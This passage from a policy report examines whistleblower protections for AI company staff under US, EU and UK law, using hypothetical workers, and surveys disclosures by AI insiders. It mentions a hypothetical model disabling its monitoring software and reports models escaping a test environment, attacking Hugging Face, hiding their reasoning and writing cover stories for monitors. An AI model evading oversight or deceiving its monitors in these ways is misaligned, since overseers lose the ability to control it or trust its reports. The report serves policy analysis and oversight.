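Direct legal protection can also change how employers behave. In most of the United States, an employer can fire a worker for almost any reason, but many states have adopted an exception for workers who blow the whistle or claim compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that the exception substantially reduced injuries. The researchers credit its spread with 14% of the fall in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and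 1994. Because the exception protects both kinds of worker, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing. Companies may have made workplaces safer because they could no longer discourage injury claims by threatening to fire people.

Protection can also encourage weak or false reports. Bigus and Momsen describe the worry that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work will report a weak claim to keep her job. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and officials who could investigate. Some employees were less productive than others, so an employer might want to dismiss one for reasons unrelated to a report. Protection increased both true and false reports. This made a report weaker evidence that someone had broken the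 rules, so more reports did not necessarily lead to more investigations.

A protection law could reduce the number of violations found if it also draws more false reports. As an invented example, suppose a regulator can investigate 25 reports a year and receives 20 true ones and five false ones. It investigates them all and finds 20 violations. After the law passes, it receives 30 true reports and 30 false ones. If it can't tell them apart and picks 25 at random, it will find about 12 or 13 violations, over a third fewer than before, even though the number of true reports has risen by half.

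Real officials can do better than choosing tips at random, because a tip that identifies the file containing the original test results is easier to check than a general complaint about safety culture. But the example suggests that a legislature that strengthens protection should also pay for more investigators.

### How often do retaliation complaints succeed?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The table adds up OSHA's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. AI staff may have to use other laws and agencies, so the numbers are only a rough guide to their chances.

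| Outcome | All 25 laws | Sarbanes-Oxley only |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 203 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settlement | 4,570 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 10,808 (57%) | 466 (58%) |
| Employee moved the case to a court | 325 (2%) | 89 (11%) |
| Withdrawn | 3,097 (16%) | 83 (10%) |
| Total | 19,003 | 803 |

About a quarter of the employees got a ruling in their favor or a settlement. The figures don't include the size of the settlements, which could range from a token payment to full compensation. Some of the dismissed complaints were presumably baseless, and some employees with good cases may have lost because they could not prove why their employer had fired them.

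Investigations are also slow. Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports that in early 2020 OSHA took an average of 279 days to close one, although the workplace safety law sets a limit of 90. That average is nearly three times the length of the 96-day training run.

OSHA's whistleblower program has since shrunk from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. New cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352 over the same period, so each employee's load grew from about 22 new cases a year to 29. The Labor Department has proposed moving to a new Office of Civil Rights 38 of the 114 employees and the complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and most of the other laws.

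### Fourteen years for one dismissal

Going to court can take much longer. Trevor Murray, a bond strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, said he told his supervisors that traders were pressing him to slant his research in their favor. UBS fired him in February 2012, and he sued the same year. A jury awarded him $900,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired UBS Strategist Rejected by Supreme Court on Whistleblowing* (2025).

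An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because Murray had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February 2024, holding that a whistleblower only has to show that the company treated him differently because of his report. A year later, the appeals court threw out the verdict again. Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025) explains that the trial judge had let jurors find for Murray if his reports "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, while the appeals court required proof that they actually affected it.

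In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to revive the award (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award*, 2025). The two sides reached a settlement in principle in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

A remedy that might arrive 14 years later does little to deter a company from firing an employee who reports. If money earns 8% a year, a $900,000 payment due in 14 years is equivalent to about $306,000 today. If the company expects a one-in-four chance of having to make that payment, its expected cost is about $77,000. That is small if the dismissal helps to protect a training run worth $50 million, as in the earlier example. The company will also have to pay its lawyers for years, but so will the employee, unless the employee's lawyers agree to wait for a share of the award.

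Her colleagues see the dismissal at once. By the time a court rules it illegal, most of them may have moved to other companies, and the hidden run will have finished long before. Faster remedies would help more, such as a court order requiring the company to keep paying the employee until the case ends.

### What anonymity can hide

Anonymity can protect whistleblowers because an employer can't single out someone it hasn't identified. Bigus and Momsen cite evidence that employees are more willing to use a hotline run by an outside organisation, possibly because it offers more anonymity. Yet only four of the 30 people in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* are known to have sought anonymity. The number is probably low partly because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous and be included in the sample.

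Investigators later identified two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, sent a secret report to the news site *The Intercept* in 2017. According to the FBI's affidavit, an audit found that six people had printed the report and that, of the six, only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the news site.

An AI company could narrow its list of suspects in the same way. Suppose 200 engineers could open the record of a training run's true compute total. If nothing else is known, each has a 0.5% chance of being the source. But the company's logs may show that only 12 engineers opened the record in the month before the tip, and three of them may have complained to their managers about the run. Each of those three then has perhaps a one-in-three chance of being the source, and a ruthless company could dismiss all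 three.

Kesselheim and colleagues found that some drug company employees became obvious suspects even though the courts kept their suits secret, because they had already complained inside the company. Reporting internally first therefore makes it much harder to report anonymously later.

The contents of a tip can also identify its source. If only two testers know that a summary was falsified and one of them reports it, a secure website can hide her internet connection, but the message could still only have come from one of two people. She could leave out details that only she knows, but officials would then have less to check.

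Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. An employer that fires an anonymous whistleblower can say it didn't know who sent the tip, which it can't credibly say if she publicly accused it a week earlier. Some whistleblowers may therefore be safer if they go public. This works better for someone whose story interests the press than for an engineer with a technical complaint about FLOP counts.

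### Pressures on AI staff

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees earn them in stages over several years. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares, with $250,000 vesting every three months for four years. If the company fires her after one year, she loses $3 million. She also always has a reason to wait a few more weeks before reporting, because the next $250,000 is never more than three months away. A 96-day training run would include at least one vesting date.

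Former employees normally keep their vested shares, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put even those at risk. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May of that year that the company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize it. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

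Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the *Vox* report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company removed it and released most former employees from their promises.

A threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and the secrecy made this one harder to challenge. A promise not to criticize a company differs from a ban on reporting a crime, and the law limits how far a contract can stop someone from talking to a regulator. But a former employee with millions of dollars at stake might need a lawyer to tell her what she could disclose. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will accept a very large loss, but it is little evidence of how many others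 would.

Work visas put a different kind of pressure on foreign staff. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. The average whistleblower in the study by Dey and colleagues took about a year to find a new job. At OSHA's 2020 pace, an investigator would close her complaint about seven months after the 60 days ended. Her family might have to leave with her, so even a large reward several years later might not persuade her to report.

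The job market for people who train the largest models is also small. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* describes the industry as relatively tight-knit and quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the "weirdly-small circle" of people in San Francisco who work on AI. This means a manager can ruin an applicant's chances with one phone call, and the applicant may never learn why she didn't get the job.

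This should frighten people only up to a point. AI companies compete hard for experienced researchers, and one of them might be happy to hire somebody who had exposed a rival. An engineer could also leave for a university or a software company that doesn't train frontier models. But she would probably earn much less there, and if she had joined the industry to work on the most advanced systems, she would have to give that up too.

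## What may AI company staff legally report today, and to whom?

As of December 2026, whether the law would protect an engineer who reports a violation depends mostly on where she works, what kind of contract she has and which government's rule the company broke.

Two hypothetical workers illustrate the differences. Ruth is an employee of a large AI developer and works in San Francisco as an infrastructure engineer. She learns that the company has trained a model far above the EU's compute threshold, plans to sell it in Europe and has not notified the European Commission. Owen is a self-employed tester on a six-month contract with the same company. He sees an unreleased model switch off its monitoring software 30 times in 200 trials. He then sees the summary that the company sent to California, which reports no failures.

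The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing or work in particular industries, such as railroads and food processing. Ruth and Owen therefore have to start with state law.

### What California protects

Most companies that train the largest models have their headquarters in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for these companies' employees. The section applies to every industry and bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. She can report it to a government agency, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

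SB 53, California's frontier AI law, created new duties, and any employee can report violations of them under section 1102.5. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives examples such as misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failure to follow the company's own safety framework, and unreported safety incidents.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when no law has been broken. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and they need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. These "covered employees" can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can deal with the problem.

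Nobody yet knows how many people that definition includes. LawAI suggests that anyone who works on information security might qualify, because one kind of critical safety incident is a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. But a court could limit the group to a few members of the safety team.

Ruth would have trouble under either law. The company broke a European rule by not giving notice of the training run, but no Californian one, because SB 53 doesn't require that notice. Section 1102.5 covers only federal, state and local law, so if the company fired her for writing to the Commission, she might have no claim. She could try to report a danger instead, but only if she counts as a covered employee, and failing to notify the Commission doesn't by itself threaten anyone's life. Her lawyer would probably look for a second violation, one of US law. If the company's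 framework promises outside testing of every large model and the company skipped it for the hidden model, Ruth can safely report that.

Owen has much better evidence of a violation of California law, since SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Labor Code protects employees, and Owen is a contractor. LawAI notes that a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time could ask a court to treat him as an employee, though six months may not be long enough. If Owen worked for an independent testing organisation instead, SB 53 still would not protect him from retaliation by the developer, even if the retaliation was for helping a government investigation.

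### The anonymous channel and the penalties

Large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief its directors every quarter. LawAI thinks the older statute would protect any employee who used the channel to report a violation of law, but a company might not give every employee access to it.

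An employee may use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim if the company punishes her. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, and it sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports to the Attorney General.

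California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial amount for a large developer. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat, because she can claim damages and ask the court for an order against the company while the case continues. The state also presumes that a punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. If Ruth reported the skipped testing and was fired two months later, the company would have to prove that the firing was not retaliation.

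Even a fully protected report might not lead to any action. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 before anyone is harmed. Reports of catastrophic risk don't require actual harm either, since such a risk is by definition something that has not happened yet, but most types of critical safety incident do. LawAI's reading therefore fits the law better than that of San Francisco Public Press, which describes SB 53 as even weaker, protecting safety reports before harm only when an employee predicts a catastrophe. The newspaper is right that predicting more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is a high bar, and an engineer who expects 20 deaths but can't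 identify a broken rule has no protection under SB 53.

### Why legislators kept it narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees. According to San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. He argued that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against their employers, and said the sponsors had tried to balance this risk against public safety.

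Reasonable arguments support his view. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability. The people responsible for safety are usually best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

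However, most of these arguments support limits on who may receive a report, and are much weaker as reasons to exclude Owen. If he tells the Attorney General about 30 missing trials, no competitor learns anything, and he knows more about those trials than most of the company's safety staff. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protect contractors who report safety hazards, and Newsom's expert panel recommended protecting contractors in AI. The worry about unfair reports is stronger, because contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, but the legislature could have held contractors to the same reasonable-cause standard as employees.

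### A federal bill that would miss both of them

The main federal proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could tell a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company.

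Under the bill, a person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs, but the bill offers no reward for reporting. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

The bill would not count the undeclared run or the false summary as a violation, because the EU's notification rule and SB 53 are not federal law. Ruth and Owen would instead have to argue that the model posed a substantial and specific danger and that the company had not responded properly. Owen could perhaps do this, since a model that disables its monitoring is a plausible danger. Ruth would find it harder, because she knows only that nobody filed a notice.

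Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the bill's most important feature is its protection for people who report dangers, because the law often lags behind the technology. They also think the bill would burden companies very little, since companies need only avoid retaliating. The bill would not protect people who went to the press or a campaign group.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, proposed a long set of amendments in July 2026 in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The most useful changes for training violations would protect reports of breaches of state AI laws and protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The first would help Owen report the false summary. The second would cover staff of outside testing organisations, who often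 have no contract with the developer.

Gitau and colleagues would also delete the words about a company's failure to respond. The current draft requires a whistleblower to prove both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response as a defense. They know of no other federal whistleblower law with this requirement. Their criticism seems right, and deleting the phrase would remove an excuse for employers without weakening the bill.

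Doubled back pay may also fall short for staff who are paid partly in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half as back pay, doubling it would give a dismissed engineer about $557,000 for each year out of work. That would only match her normal pay, and she might also have lost shares that had since risen in value. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as back pay, so the amendments would name equity explicitly.

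The remaining proposals deal mainly with retaliation:

- fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and possible prison sentences for managers who retaliate
- a 90-day presumption like California's, and court orders that keep people in their jobs during a case
- permission to stay and work in the country for employees whose visas are at risk
- protection for refusing an unlawful order or helping a colleague to report
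- protection for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

The proposed fine could reach $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, 10,000 times California's maximum. The last proposal, direct protection for public disclosures, will probably meet the most resistance. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unprecedented in the United States.

### Will Congress pass it?

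The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

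In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the defense bill the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The final text can still change as the two chambers negotiate. If the protections don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

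Protections for AI whistleblowers might also pass as part of a broader draft law, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on retaliation against them. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the same draft would override state AI laws for three years. If that removed SB 53's duties, Californian employees would no longer have violations of those duties to report under section 1102.5, even if the Labor Code itself stayed the same.

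Democrats will control both houses from January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists independent testing, legal liability and electricity costs among their plans, but does not mention whistleblowers. It also warns that any AI legislation is unlikely to become law while President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, can veto it. The whistleblower bill probably has better prospects than most, because it has prominent Republican sponsors and would not regulate how companies build their models. But it had the same advantages in 2025 and still spent more than a year in committee.

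### False statements to investors

Anthropic's staff also gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. The Act protects people at listed companies who report shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this can include companies with AI products. Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft already had this protection. An employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the separate protections in the Dodd-Frank Act cover only people who report to the SEC itself, which can also pay a reward for a tip.

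Suppose Ruth and Owen's company is publicly listed and tells investors in its annual report that the new model passed all its safety tests. If the 30 deleted trials would matter to a reasonable investor, that statement may be securities fraud, and someone who reported it would no longer need SB 53 for protection. The fraud would also violate federal law, so the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover it too.

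In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. If Owen worked for a testing firm that the company had hired, his firm could not legally fire him for reporting the fraud. It is less clear whether the law would stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm, or protect Owen while he is self-employed.

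The securities route is poorly suited to reporting an undeclared run. Investors can sue over a false statement or a misleading half-truth, but in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule when a company simply says nothing. A company that never mentions a training run to investors may therefore deceive the Commission without defrauding its shareholders. But if the company's annual report claims that it complies with the EU's AI rules, Ruth can report that claim as false or misleading.

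The false statement also has to be important to investors. A possible EU fine or a ban on selling the model in Europe might meet that test, but California's small penalty probably would not. Securities law protects people who lost money on shares, so it could fail to cover a hidden training run that endangered the public but pleased investors.

An older criminal law may help people the other statutes don't cover. It sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for retaliating against anyone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense. The person doesn't have to be an employee, so the law could cover Owen if he reported securities fraud to the FBI. But he couldn't enforce it himself, because only prosecutors can bring a criminal case.

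### The same two people in New York, Lyon and London

New York's RAISE Act relies on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a whistleblower law that is already in force and is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. If Owen worked in New York, he would probably be protected today. Ruth would still have to report such a danger, or a breach of American law, to be protected.

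In the EU, both would be in a much stronger position. On 24 November 2025, the AI Office opened a tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. However, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Before then, a person who used the tool had to rely for protection on a broader national law, or show that the breach also fell into an area the directive already covered, such as product safety. The Digital Omnibus, the package of AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mostly about delaying duties on high-risk systems and did not change this date.

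The directive protects employees, former employees, self-employed contractors, and people who work for a company's suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can go to the authorities without telling the company first. Canceling a contractor's contract counts as retaliation. If Ruth worked in Lyon, she could report the undeclared run to the AI Office, and her employer would have to prove that any later punishment was unrelated to her report. Owen could report a falsified test result to the same office if the company had submitted the result there, or if the falsification broke another AI Act duty.

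The directive can also protect people who go to the press. They qualify if they reported to the authorities first and got no appropriate action in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger. National authorities normally have three months to give feedback, nearly as long as the 96-day run in the earlier example.

Ruth could also message the AI Office from San Francisco. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and those would probably not stop a Californian employer from firing someone who works in California. If a company trained in the United States and sold in Europe, most of the people who know about a violation could be left without European protection.

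The United Kingdom has no law that requires companies to declare training runs, but its whistleblower law would suit Ruth well. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that she is acting in the public interest and that someone has broken a legal obligation, including one under another country's law. An engineer in London could therefore report a breach of the EU AI Act to her employer, or to a British regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit. Reporting to the AI Office in Brussels would be riskier, because reports to anyone else must meet stricter conditions. British law covers agency staff and many contractors, but may exclude someone who is genuinely in business for himself, as Owen might be.

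### What they may take with them

A whistleblower who is protected from dismissal can still face a lawsuit or even prosecution for wrongly revealing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The size of a training run, the number of chips and the results of unpublished tests could all qualify.

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given Americans immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Owen can therefore give the Attorney General the original test results without committing a trade-secret offense, although the company can still end his contract. Ruth has less protection because the immunity does not extend to disclosures to officials in Brussels. She could take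 the documents to her lawyer, but it is uncertain whether the immunity covers a suspected breach of European law.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and SB 53 bars the company from punishing her for it. But if her report includes trade secrets, the trade-secret immunity may not apply, because she isn't reporting a suspected violation. She would be safer describing the danger in general terms and telling officials which records to request. In the EU, by contrast, a whistleblower who meets the directive's conditions can lawfully disclose trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach.

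Confidentiality agreements cause trouble mainly because people don't know which parts a court would enforce. American judges sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, and California bars employers from adopting policies that stop employees from reporting violations. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 to the Attorney General. A federal rule, the SEC's Rule 21F-17, makes it illegal to impede someone from contacting the SEC, including through a contract, and a company can break it even if nobody was silenced. OpenAI staff relied on securities rules of this kind in 2024, when their lawyers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. AIWI wants Congress to add a rule modeled on the SEC's to the federal bill.

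The table assumes that Ruth and Owen work in the place where each law applies.

| Protected by | Who | For reporting what | To whom | Ruth, undeclared run | Owen, falsified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Not for the EU breach alone | No, unless a court treats him as an employee |
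| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act | Only if she is covered and the run poses a catastrophic danger | No, for the same reason |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific public dangers | Managers and public bodies | Only if there is a danger or a breach of American law | Probably |
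| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud and violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Only if the company misled investors | Uncertain while self-employed; better if a testing firm employs him |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | Yes | Yes, if the result breaches the AI Act |
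| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | Breaches of legal obligations in any country, and dangers to health or safety | Employers and listed regulators; others under stricter conditions | Yes, most safely to her employer | Probably, if he counts as a worker |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (**not yet law**) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and dangers the company mishandled | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Only if there is a danger | Only if there is a danger or a federal violation |

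## What have AI insiders reported so far?

No AI insider is publicly known to have exposed an undeclared training run or a falsified filing. Most disclosures have been general warnings or accounts of unsafe practices, with staff telling journalists, lawmakers and millions of people online that their companies move too fast and guard their models poorly. A few insiders have accused a company of breaking its own promises, and hardly any have accused one of breaking the law.

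### Warnings about the whole industry

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

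The letter's signatories offered no evidence about any particular model. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 later required large developers to provide anonymous reporting channels and protected some reports of dangers even when no law had been broken, though it is unclear how much the letter influenced these provisions.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had done research at the two companies for three years, so he knew how they trained models, but he published no documents and accused neither company of a specific illegal act.

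Some of Anthropic's senior staff agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that AI development needed to slow down.

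On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). This claim was more specific than his posts, and an inspector with access to a company's code reviews could check it.

Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Turner said that before testifying, he sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the 25 pages.

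*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the New York City Council that they took safety seriously but could not put a number on the worst-case risk. SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena. One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

### Unsafe practices

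The best-supported disclosure came from two OpenAI employees who had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on those emails, which the newspaper's reporters saw. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

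凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) gives a fuller account of the story. It reports that executives told the two employees that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

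The emails show that executives had received a specific warning about the weakness, a fact outsiders could not have learned from the hack. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the hack. Whether ignoring the warning broke SB 53 depends on what OpenAI promised about monitoring in its published framework.

OpenAI did act on later concerns. In September 2026 it paused training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed to keep one off the internet. On 28 September, the day before the *Times* story, it announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. Internal reports can evidently influence the company's decisions, even though it had dismissed earlier ones only a few months before. By then, however, the Hugging Face hack had made them much harder to ignore.

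Other OpenAI staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They complained to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In October, federal agents charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

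One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. Restricting access makes sense as protection against spies, but it also leaves fewer people who might stumble on a violation.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on conversations in November with more than two dozen people inside and outside the companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought companies should stop training new models altogether. The sources also described a debate inside the companies, so executives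 already knew about at least part of this.

These sources came closer than anyone else to reporting the internal use of a dangerous model. But they gave Mills their own accounts rather than published test results, and using such a model internally is legal in California. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays to a recent model's pretraining. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks and said that no incident had prompted it. Mills's story probably didn't cause this delay, since Anthropic had already mentioned delays when she asked for comment.

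Some of Mills's sources want the most capable models to stay inside the companies permanently. If that happened, outsiders could never test the models directly, and employees would remain the main source of information about them.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, is harder to classify. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an OpenAI spokesperson said they had gone "outside established company procedures".

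In an open letter on 8 October 2026, the three denied mishandling information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, accusing the three of a "significant breach of trust" and denying that it had punished them for speaking up about safety.

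It is unclear what information they shared, if any, so an outsider can't judge who is right. Even if the material had shown that OpenAI broke the law, the California statutes mainly protect reports to officials and certain colleagues, so sending it to a private research group would have been risky. Fair or not, the firings could frighten other employees.

### Broken promises and broken laws

Two disclosures from 2024 resemble training violations more closely, although no training-stage rule applied at the time. In one of them, Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then looked again and confirmed that it had. If a company's SB 53 framework required that kind of approval today, skipping it would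 be illegal.

The other promise was OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Several people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* in May 2024 that it never received that much. Satellite images and power data could not have revealed this, because they don't show how a company divides its chips between teams. METR had planned to examine a similar split at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check.

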